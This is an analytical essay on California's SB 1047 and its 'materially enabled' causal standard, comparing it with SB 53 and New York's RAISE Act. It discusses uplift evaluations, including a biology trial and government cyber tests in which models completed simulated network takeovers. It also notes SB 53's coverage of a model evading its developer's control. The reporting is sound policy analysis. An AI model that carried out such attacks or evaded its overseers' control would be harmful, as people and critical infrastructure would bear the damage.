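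But long use of a phrase does not make its application predictable in a new field. Judges know what reasonable care means for a driver because millions of people drive and thousands of crashes have reached court. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier model releases. A court is supposed to judge a developer by what it knew at the time, but jurors who have just heard about hundreds of deaths may find that hard. Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, preferred the old wording. "Who evaluates this?" he asked about reasonable care in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. A court would have evaluated it, with help from the factors listed in the bill.

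The harm standard itself had two vague elements, which drew unequal attention. One was the catch-all for "other grave harms". In its July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove "a vague catch-all critical harm provision", but they kept it. Miers was still complaining about a broad catch-all in September. A creative Attorney General could have used the wording to cover unlisted harms, but only those as severe as a mass-casualty attack or $500 million of infrastructure damage. Deleting it would have given developers more certainty but excluded some real catastrophes, such as a radiological attack that kills nobody.

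The main industry letters hardly discuss the other vague element, "materially". a16z's letter quotes an older phrase, "causing or enabling", which doesn't include the word. Anthropic used the word itself when it suggested that a developer should share liability if its safety protocol fell short of best practice "in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe".

Anthropic's version was narrower than the bill's in one respect, because it required the *defect in the protocol* to have contributed to the catastrophe, while the definition of critical harm required only that the *model* had. A developer with a sloppy protocol would escape liability under Anthropic's test if a perfect protocol would have made no difference. But Anthropic is unlikely to have proposed "materially" as the solution if the word was too vague for a company to follow.

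OpenAI's complaint is difficult to assess because it was so general. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, OpenAI thought the bill would create an uncertain legal environment and preferred federal regulation, while Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development. Wiener answered in August that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. OpenAI's complaint may have been sincere, but it is not evidence that a particular phrase was too broad.

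### Knowledge that only specialists can find

The exclusion for public information was meant to reassure developers that they would not be liable for repeating what was already in libraries. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is sympathetic to the bill, said the exclusion left only "marginal risks" in scope and not "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". Critics replied that the August wording protected only what an ordinary person could reasonably get, which leaves out most of science even though it is public.

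If a biologist posted free lectures that trained thousands of students, and one viewer used them to make a weapon, few people would want to hold the biologist liable. It seems odd to treat an AI developer differently if its model explains the same published science equally well, and a law that did so might discourage the clear explanations that make AI useful.

The comparison to a lecture fails when the help becomes personal, because a lecture is the same for everyone. A model can answer one person's questions for weeks, find the errors in his procedure and suggest what to try next. A human tutor who did that for someone with an obvious interest in mass murder would be in serious trouble, even if every fact came from a textbook.

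One commenter on Mowshowitz's guide proposed changing the exclusion to cover anything a human expert could have supplied. The commenter argued that some people can already write computer viruses, and that the law should cover only things no expert can do yet, such as designing frightening new pathogens. The commenter was willing to limit the change to cyberattacks.

For biological weapons, this proposal would have defeated much of the bill's purpose. Very few experts would help a terrorist, and a model that gives expert help to anyone who asks removes that obstacle. The proposal is more persuasive for cyberattacks, because criminals with the necessary skills already sell their services. But "materially enabled" would probably have excluded help that the attackers would otherwise have hired, so the bill already partly addressed this concern.

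The critics were right that "it was all on the internet" would not always have been a defense, and Calvin's virology example indicates that the sponsors intended this. But losing the exclusion would not by itself have made a developer liable. The state would still have had to prove that the model materially enabled the harm and that the developer had broken one of its duties. A plain explanation of difficult science would rarely have met those conditions.

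### Would uncertainty have deterred developers anyway?

Fear of liability can change a company's behavior even if the company would not be liable. a16z conceded that courts could clarify the bill over time, but argued that uncertainty would have a chilling effect in the short term, when AI development mattered most. This argument could be right even if the critics misread almost every clause.

Such fears would have especially affected open releases. When a company publishes a model's weights, many of the benefits go to startups, researchers and hobbyists, while the company bears the legal risk. Suppose it expects to gain $5 million from a release, mostly in goodwill and free improvements. A 1 percent chance of the maximum penalty for a first violation on a $100 million model would cost it $100,000 on average, too little to matter. But a 1 percent chance of having to pay for a $1 billion disaster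 would cost it $10 million on average, so a cautious company would keep the weights private.

But that larger risk would mostly have existed without SB 1047, because victims could already sue for negligence. The bill added the Attorney General's power to sue, penalties, and a paper trail of protocols and audits that plaintiffs could use in court. A developer that had behaved well could use the same paper trail in its defense. The bill therefore added some deterrence, but considerably less than the size of a catastrophe would suggest.

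Critics offered thin evidence for a chilling effect. Both a16z and Lofgren pointed out that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules, and a16z added that Apple might delay its AI features there. These cases show that large companies hold products back when they dislike the legal risk, but neither shows how a company would respond to a duty of reasonable care. The article a16z cited on Apple attributes the delay to Europe's "big tech law", not to liability for disasters.

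Critics also predicted subtler effects. a16z expected lawyers to fill the annual statements with every risk they could think of, making the statements nearly useless. This was most likely under the threat of perjury, but could have happened without it. Miers feared that developers would avoid searching for flaws, because each discovery could later count as evidence against them. Under the final text, however, choosing not to look would have weakened a developer's defense, because a court judging its care would have had to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

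Some of the fear came from false claims, such as the idea that developers could go to prison for failing to anticipate misuse, which better information could have corrected. But even well-informed developers would have had doubts about what "materially enabled" meant until a court decided a case. That ruling might never have come, because a case would have required a catastrophe.

The most useful evidence on this question from a company the bill would have regulated is Anthropic's letter to Newsom of 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic described the text from the appropriations committee as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain.

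Anthropic counted responsibility for downstream harm among the bill's benefits. In its view, the bill clarified existing negligence law so that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks. The bill also tied their liability to the quality of their safety protocols, which Anthropic thought would give every company a reason to write one that worked. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable.

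Anthropic's remaining concerns were about enforcement before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction under any part of the bill, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". Auditors would have to measure compliance with requirements as open-ended as reasonable care, under rules from a state agency, and Anthropic was concerned that the wording was ambiguous. It also listed broad whistleblower protections and short deadlines for incident reports. It did not list "materially enabled" or repeat its July request to delete the catch-all.

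Anthropic's support is good evidence that a leading developer could accept the causal standard. It is much weaker evidence about open-weight models, because Anthropic keeps its main models' weights private and already had a safety protocol of the kind the bill required. Requiring such protocols of its competitors would have burdened Anthropic relatively little. Even this support depended on the state taking a "judicious approach" to implementation, which no wording could guarantee.

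### The complaint that the bill was too weak

Other people thought the amendments favored developers too much. Kohler reported on 11 September that some advocates saw the final bill as a watered-down compromise because it narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, dropped the perjury clause and switched to "reasonable care". Bengio supported the bill but called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Mowshowitz, another supporter, thought some of the changes Anthropic had requested weakened the bill's protections somewhat.

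Brookings went further and wrote that the limits on enforcement had significantly reduced the bill's protective power. It overstated the change by saying that the Attorney General could sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic was complaining at the time that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions earlier. But the bill no longer allowed fines for lapses that were merely dangerous, and fines are easier to obtain than an order to stop a release.

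Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, dismissed the same amendments as "window dressing", according to SC Media. He and Brookings disagreed sharply because they had different concerns. The amendments changed when the state could punish a developer, but a developer was still responsible for other people's misuse of its model, which was a16z's main objection.

Some people, though fewer, argued that the harm standard itself had become too narrow. Even if the attack in Ball's example poisoned a city's water and killed hundreds, the cyberattack item would not cover it, because the model neither gave precise instructions nor conducted the attack. The state would have had to rely on the catch-all that Anthropic wanted to delete, and prove that the hacker could not have gotten a convincing email some other way.

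## What would developers and auditors have had to show before release?

SB 1047 required a developer to publish its safety protocol before training a model, then assess the model and keep records of the tests. The developer did not have to convince the state that the model was safe, or get an auditor's approval, before releasing it. Its first statement to the Attorney General, which included the outcome of the assessment, was due within 30 days after the model's first use or release.

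The developer still needed good evidence, because an auditor, the Attorney General or a court might later examine its decision. The legal standard was mostly reasonable care, which requires much less than proof. Proof would have been impossible to provide because, as Brookings pointed out, it is hard to draw out everything a leading language model can do, and the methods for doing so were still developing.

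### Capability, risk and contribution

The bill raised three questions about a model, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | When it arose | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm? | Before release | Tests of what the model can do, alone or with a user |
| Is there an unreasonable risk that it *will* do so? | Before release, and for as long as the model is available | The same tests, plus evidence about safeguards and likely attackers |
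| Did it cause or materially enable a harm that happened? | After the harm | Usage logs, forensic evidence and the attackers' other options |

Suppose a model without its safeguards raises the share of untrained people who can finish a difficult laboratory task from 10 to 30 percent, but with them raises it only to 11 percent. If the task is an important step towards a weapon, the model is probably "reasonably capable" of materially enabling a critical harm. Whether the remaining risk is unreasonable depends on other facts, such as how long the safeguards will hold and how many people want such a weapon.

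Neither answer shows whether the model contributed to a particular attack. If a terrorist tries the model a year later, but it refuses every dangerous request and he uses a stolen manual instead, the model did not materially enable his attack. Conversely, a developer might carefully conclude that its model is not capable of such harm and be wrong. The harm would then count as critical, but the mistake alone would not show that the developer had broken a duty.

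The bill does not specify whether the developer should assess the model's capability with safeguards on or off. Safeguards have their own paragraph in the list of pre-release duties, so the capability assessment probably concerns the model without them. If the assessment included safeguards, a developer could report that a dangerous model was not capable of harm because it usually refused to help.

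### What the tests had to cover

Under the California Legislature's final text, the protocol had to identify a procedure for evaluating whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, taking safeguards into account "as appropriate". If a model stays on the developer's servers, it makes sense to test the version that customers will use and to look for ways around its safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the weights, tests with the safeguards on reveal little, because people who download the model can remove the safeguards.

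The protocol also had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of later modifications. The bill defined modifications broadly and set no minimum cost for them, so the tests had to cover cheap fine-tunes even if the apparent drafting error in the definition of "derivative" excluded those fine-tunes from that definition.

No developer could test every modification. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee that its model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used almost a third of the original computing power. Committee staff cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at about 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). They also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples. The staff estimated that those examples would contain roughly 200,000 tokens,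 or one 65-millionth of the number used to train GPT-4.

The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the threshold later. The final text also eased the problem by requiring a reasonable procedure rather than a guarantee. A developer could have tried to make a few dangerous versions of its model, for example by removing the safeguards, training it on relevant scientific papers and connecting it to specialized software. If none of those versions turned out to be dangerous, that would be decent evidence that milder modifications wouldn't be either, though somebody might still find a better method after release.

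The tests also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to modify or create other models. This is harder to test than whether the model can help with a weapon, because the danger would come from a second model that does not exist yet.

Developers would also have had to reevaluate their procedures, safeguards and models' capabilities every year, and to consider industry best practices and guidance from federal standards bodies. The state's own guidance on preventing unreasonable risks was not due until 1 January 2027, a year after the first audits, so developers would have had to work out much of this for themselves.

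### Records, and tracing harm to a model

The developer would have had to record the specific tests it used and their results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and keep these records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward. The bill did not give the public a right to see them, but auditors could have seen whatever unredacted material they needed.

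A useful record would need to specify the exact model version, prompts, tools, scoring rules and amount of computing the model could use on each attempt. Small changes in these can greatly alter the result. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a later version of one model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version. If a developer had recorded only the model's name, no one could have repeated its test.

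The duties before release applied to derivatives as well as to the original model, so a developer that released a stronger version could not safely have relied on tests of the weaker one.

A separate duty would have required developers to make harms traceable to the model. The March 2024 draft also required them to make harms traceable to "any user responsible", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final text dropped the reference to users, which reduced the pressure on companies to identify their customers.

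For a model on its own servers, a developer could have met this duty largely by keeping logs. Meeting it would have been much harder for downloaded copies, which send nothing back to the developer. The duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", so it alone would not have prohibited open release. But open release would have left investigators with much less evidence in cases where they might have had to work out which of several models was involved.

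### What the auditors would have checked

The auditor had to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply. The audit report also had to list any violations, with recommendations, and include an assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had enough authority to do the job. The lead auditor had to sign the report.

An auditor would not have had to prove a model was safe or repeat the developer's experiments. If the protocol called for a test with 50 participants and the developer used 12, the auditor would have had to report the discrepancy. If the developer ran the test as described but missed a danger that nobody could reasonably have spotted, the auditor could properly have found no violation.

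Checking compliance was not entirely separate from judging safety, though, because the audit covered every requirement in section 22603, including the release ban. An auditor who found internal emails describing an obviously unreasonable risk could not have ignored them just because the paperwork was in order. Anthropic's concern that auditors would have to measure something as open-ended as reasonable care therefore had some merit.

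Independent audits were a response to a weakness in the early drafts. In March the bill mentioned third-party audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and supported the bill, objected in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework". The institute wanted either state audits or mandatory audits by certified outsiders.

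The June amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final text would have started audits in 2026, two years earlier, but it made them annual and dropped the certificate. A company could therefore have released a model months before the first audit of that release.

Auditors could have faced penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. The penalty clause specifically cites violations of paragraph (6), which requires the developer to publish the report. This looks like a mistake, because the ban on knowing misrepresentations by auditors is in paragraph (7). The error would have mattered little, since another part of the clause covers any intentional or reckless violation by an auditor.

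### From a test result to a critical harm

The bill did not prescribe a type of test. To support a conclusion about materially enabling a critical harm, however, an assessment of misuse would need a chain of evidence with five links:

1. **A realistic user.** The people in the test should resemble those who might attempt the harm. Novices, trained scientists and organized groups may benefit in very different ways.
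2. **A baseline.** Testers need to know how well the same kind of people do without the model. The closest baseline in the bill is the public-information exclusion, which counts what an ordinary person can reasonably get from sources other than covered models.
3. **A measured difference.** This is the model's *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in AI safety research, the word means an increase in human capability that results from access to AI.
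4. **The effect of safeguards.** A model that helps only after a month of skilled work to get around its safeguards is less of a risk than one that helps immediately.
5. **A step from task to catastrophe.** Somebody has to argue from success in a laboratory or a simulation to mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

A controlled trial can show quite rigorously what difference access to a model makes, because random assignment makes the groups similar in everything else. It provides much less evidence about the last link in the causal chain, from that difference to actual harm. If a model acts alone, there may be no user to study, and the evidence will instead be about how much of the task the model can complete by itself.

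### A biology trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

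The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that represent parts of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The researchers gave them equipment, materials and goals, but no scientific instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

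That interval is very wide, ranging from a success rate about three quarters lower with access to the models to one 2.6 times as high. The trial therefore can't rule out a doubling, the level at which averages alone could begin to support causation in a civil case. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so if the models had truly doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

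Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

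A developer in 2025 could have cited this trial as evidence that its model gave novices little help, but not that the model was incapable of materially enabling an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a complete project, so the trial left out several obstacles that real attackers face. It may also have understated what a determined user could get from a model. Four in ten participants with model access never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

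The design differs from the bill's comparison in two further ways. The control group had no language models at all, whereas the baseline under the bill's public-information exclusion would have included help from models too small for the bill to cover. The measured uplift is therefore probably larger than the uplift that mattered legally. Participants could also switch freely between three companies' models, so the result does not show what any one of them contributed.

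The kind of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, including virology questions and programming tasks. Such tests are quicker than laboratory studies and can cover far more topics, but someone who can answer a question about a procedure may not be able to carry it out. Hong and colleagues warned that knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a laboratory.

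### A cyberattack evaluation

Testing is easier in cybersecurity, because the model can do the work on a computer. RAND, a policy research organization, first tried the same approach as the biologists. Its paper *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for AISI, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. The uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with it.

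That finding was soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) concluded that the AI agents available that April had made these abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An agent carries out a sequence of actions by itself, so the user's skill matters less. A trial of people typing questions into a chatbot would have missed most of this change.

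AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, are an example of an evaluation without human participants. For the tests described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover. It estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours.

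Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. By May, the stronger version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, focused on the technology that controls physical equipment, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

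With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. But a few successes may be enough to show the capability, since an attacker can try repeatedly. AISI also found that performance was still improving at the largest computing budget it allowed, so the model could probably have done better with more.

The bigger uncertainty comes from the simulated networks, which had no active defenders and where the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks under those conditions, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

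The two studies therefore cover different parts of the chain:

| Link | Biology trial | AISI's cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic user | Novices working alone; leaves out experts and teams | Someone who directs the model and already has network access |
| Baseline | Internet without language models | Estimated human working time, and earlier models; no control group |
| Measured result | No significant difference in overall success, with a wide range of uncertainty | Complete attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 |
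| Safeguards | Left to judgment; the models' safety classifiers were off | Left to judgment; no comparison with and without safeguards |
| Critical harm | Left to judgment | Left to judgment |

The cyber result is better evidence that a model is "reasonably capable" of an attack than the biology result is that a model cannot help with one. Under the bill's cyberattack item, a model could satisfy the causal test by conducting the attack itself, so a developer with AISI's results could have seen the danger without measuring uplift. The developer would still have had to judge whether such an attack could cripple critical infrastructure and do enough damage to meet the bill's threshold.

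### Could anyone test for $500 million of damage?

In the spring of 2024, the Future of Life Institute called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and thought it would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". It wanted lawmakers to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, so that developers would have to address a model's ability to help attack critical infrastructure regardless of how much damage might result. It also wanted the harm from weapons to include property damage.

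The institute was right about testing, because a simulated network has no customers who lose power and no hospitals that close. Even after a real attack, the amount of damage can be hard to determine, and estimates for MafiaBoy's attack differ widely. Mass casualties, the other threshold, are no easier to measure in a laboratory.

Without the threshold, however, the bill would have applied its strictest duties to ordinary computer crime, because many models can help with a minor attack on a water company or a hospital. Lawmakers kept the $500 million figure, and the later change to "reasonable care" made it more manageable. A developer could have combined its test results with evidence about past attacks and explained its estimate, without having to demonstrate $500 million of damage in a test.

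Such an estimate can be written as a simple product:

extra critical harms per year = *N* × *u* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts each year, *u* is how much the model increases an attempt's chance of success, and *h* is the share of successful attacks that reach the threshold. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, the model adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and 1 successful attack in 50 reaches the threshold. The model then adds 0.02 critical harms a year, or about one every 50 years. If there are 200 attempts instead, it adds about one every five years. The experiments discussed above help estimate only *u*, and *N* and *h* may be far more uncertain.

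Experts' forecasts show how much depends on those other numbers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the biology trial. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

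The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or attack, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent succeeded with language models and 5 percent without. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent.

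In the forecasters' view, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would go with roughly twice the risk of a disaster. This is an informed opinion about the whole world's risk, not a measurement of the risk from one company's model. But a developer would have had to make a similar judgment, because no experiment could replace it. The bill could reasonably demand that the developer state its assumptions, so that an auditor or a court could examine them.

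### Would there have been enough time?

Rigorous trials are slow. The biology trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, according to an account by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out while the trial was in progress. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

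The trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2 percent of the $100 million that the smallest covered model would have cost to train, so money was not the main obstacle. METR's author thought too few people could organize such trials well, and proposed running them about twice a year. Between trials, companies would use faster tests and check them against the latest trial.

A court would probably have accepted something similar as reasonable care. It is hard to see how SB 1047 could have required a year-long trial for every model when no developer did this. But a developer would have had to be careful with old results. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, models could handle tasks almost six times as long by the end of a year-long trial.

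According to METR, the proposal works only if a release is reversible. If a trial finds a danger after a company releases a model on its own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do this for published weights. A developer of an open-weight model would therefore have needed better evidence before release, or a wider margin for error, to show the same degree of care.

The author also recommended deciding in advance which trial results should trigger the use of safeguards, and building those safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to develop. SB 1047 did not explicitly require developers to set such triggers for release. The protocol it required had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, but a developer could have left the decision to release a model largely to judgment.

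### Anthropic's own thresholds

Some companies have written their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, provides for risk reports and external review. This resembles the bill's mix of self-assessment and outside scrutiny, although a company can change its own policy at any time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses different causal wording from the bill. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier 2026 version by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic recommends that at certain levels of capability, all developers should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This standard compares the world with and without the model, so it is closer to the "significantly more difficult" test that lawmakers removed from SB 1047 in June 2024 than to "materially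 enable".

The two standards could lead to different results when several companies have similar models. If a dangerous capability is already widely available, a company could argue that releasing one more model may not make a catastrophe *significantly more likely*. That argument would probably have been weaker under SB 1047, because the bill's exclusion for public information was limited. On the other hand, requiring a "strong argument" seems more demanding than requiring reasonable care, because it applies to the developer's conclusion as well as its effort.

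Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following that recommendation. GovAI reports that the company promises only to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry, some of which it had presented as its own commitments in earlier versions. Anthropic does commit to certain protections regardless of what its competitors do. For example, when a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the company will maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include automated filters on the model's use, access controls and security measures.

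That arrangement is simpler to audit than the bill's, because reaching a threshold triggers a known set of protections, whereas SB 1047 left developers to decide which safeguards were appropriate. But thresholds can also be vague. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research after readers pointed out that the wording about doubling the rate of progress was unclear.

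Changes in company policies could also have affected what the law required. Courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers, so if the leading companies had all weakened their commitments, each would have looked better by comparison. But that comparison would have been only one factor, and a court could still have decided that the whole industry was careless.

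## How did later laws word the link between a model and a harm?

SB 1047's phrase briefly became law in New York. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. Three months later, she signed amendments that replaced the phrase with "materially contribute", the wording of SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047. A 2026 California bill on chatbots for children uses an older legal term, "proximately caused".

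The verbs differ, but the bigger differences are in which harms each text covers and what a company has to do about them.

| Text | Causal link | Human wrongdoers | Exclusions | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer's activities "will materially contribute" to the harm | No separate clause, but most cyberattacks that people direct fall outside | Public information; lawful federal activity; combined software to which the model made no material contribution | Disclosure and reporting |
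| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of a model | Harm counts only if the developer was a substantial factor and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable | None listed | Safeguards, reporting and a ban on unreasonably risky deployment |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026, effective January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Developer may still argue that someone else was responsible | Same as SB 53 | Disclosure and reporting |
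| SB 1119, as of 1 July 2026 | Harm "proximately caused" by use of a chatbot | No separate clause | None listed | Risk assessment, safeguards, penalties and private lawsuits |

### "Materially contribute" in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" either to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its training cost.

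The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
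- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Contribute", the verb in SB 53, suggests a weaker link to the harm than SB 1047's "enable". A model that saves a team of trained chemists two weeks contributes to their attack but doesn't make it possible. "Contribute" also fits California's substantial-factor test, which concerns contributions to a harm, so a court could apply that test with its usual but-for limit. Judging by the verb alone, SB 53 is probably no narrower than SB 1047 and may be slightly broader.

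The rest of the definition is much narrower. If a group planning a chemical attack uses a model to translate letters and keep accounts, nobody needs to decide whether the help was material, because it wasn't expert-level assistance in making a weapon. The definition also requires foreseeability, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not mention, and makes the developer's own conduct part of the main test, whereas SB 1047 dealt with it in an exclusion.

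SB 53 does not cover most cyberattacks that people commit with a model's help. The July 2025 version of the bill was broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included helping a hacker write a convincing email to a water plant. The enacted text covers only attacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

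Oddly, an AI agent's attack is less likely to count under this definition if the criminal using the agent supervises it closely. An agent left to attack a company's network on its own is arguably without oversight, but not if the criminal approves each step. The Legislature listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its concerns in the law's findings, but the definition covers only part of it.

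SB 53's thresholds are clearer than SB 1047's. SB 53 replaces the undefined "mass casualties" with "more than 50 people", and it applies both this threshold and its $1 billion damage threshold to every kind of incident. If terrorists use a model's expert help to build a radiological device that contaminates a city center, the harm can count even if nobody dies, provided the damage exceeds $1 billion. SB 1047 could have covered that attack only through its catch-all for other grave harms, which SB 53 does not have. SB 53 also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, which removes one way of inflating the loss from a cyberattack.

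The term "single incident" may be hard to apply. The July version also included a "scheme, or course of conduct". If an agent steals $5 million a day for a year, the total passes $1 billion, but a developer could argue that the thefts were hundreds of separate incidents.

### Why California changed the test

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis written in September, says that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include the refined definitions and the new exclusion for public information, but not the reduction of the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition.

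The committee also explained why SB 53 covers the kinds of incident it does. Newsom's working group had recommended that policymakers focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI models add to what society already faces from older technologies such as search engines. The committee wrote that each capability on the list would once have required expert-level knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, for example, but a frontier model could put that information together and guide the person through making one.

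This reasoning is counterfactual, like the "hazardous capability" test in SB 1047's early drafts. SB 53 doesn't require a direct comparison between the world with the model and the world without it, but lawmakers used that comparison to choose the categories, and the term "expert-level" partly reflects it. A developer could still argue that help was not material if the attackers had an equally good adviser.

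The committee's discussion of the definition does not explain why "contribute" replaced "enable". The drafters may have wanted a word closer to existing tort law, or one without SB 1047's history. The phrase "materially contribute" was already available in SB 1047's combined-software exclusion.

### The new exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data, including those too small to count as frontier models.

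SB 53's wording helps with the example of a model that turns obscure virology papers into a usable plan. Under SB 1047, the argument was about whether an "ordinary person" could reasonably access the scattered papers. Under SB 53, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the papers are public but the plan isn't available in a similar form. If the same plan appears in a specialist's manual that anyone can download, the exclusion probably does apply, even if an ordinary person would never have found the manual.

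Under SB 1047, information from a small or old AI model could also count as public. Under SB 53, no foundation model counts as a public source, so the exclusion for public information will not grow merely because small models get better. A developer can still point to an ordinary website where someone has posted a model's answer.

The exclusion for combined software is simpler than SB 1047's. It applies if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm", without SB 1047's reference to the other software's ability to cause harm. This exclusion adds little to the main test, which already requires a material contribution. The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government has no counterpart in SB 1047's definition.

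SB 53 has no term like "covered model derivative". A lightly altered copy of an open-weight frontier model probably still counts as a frontier model, because more than 10^26 operations went into training it. A small model trained on a frontier model's outputs probably does not count. If that small model causes harm, SB 53 covers the harm only if a frontier model was also involved in one of the listed ways.

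### Why the phrase matters less in SB 53

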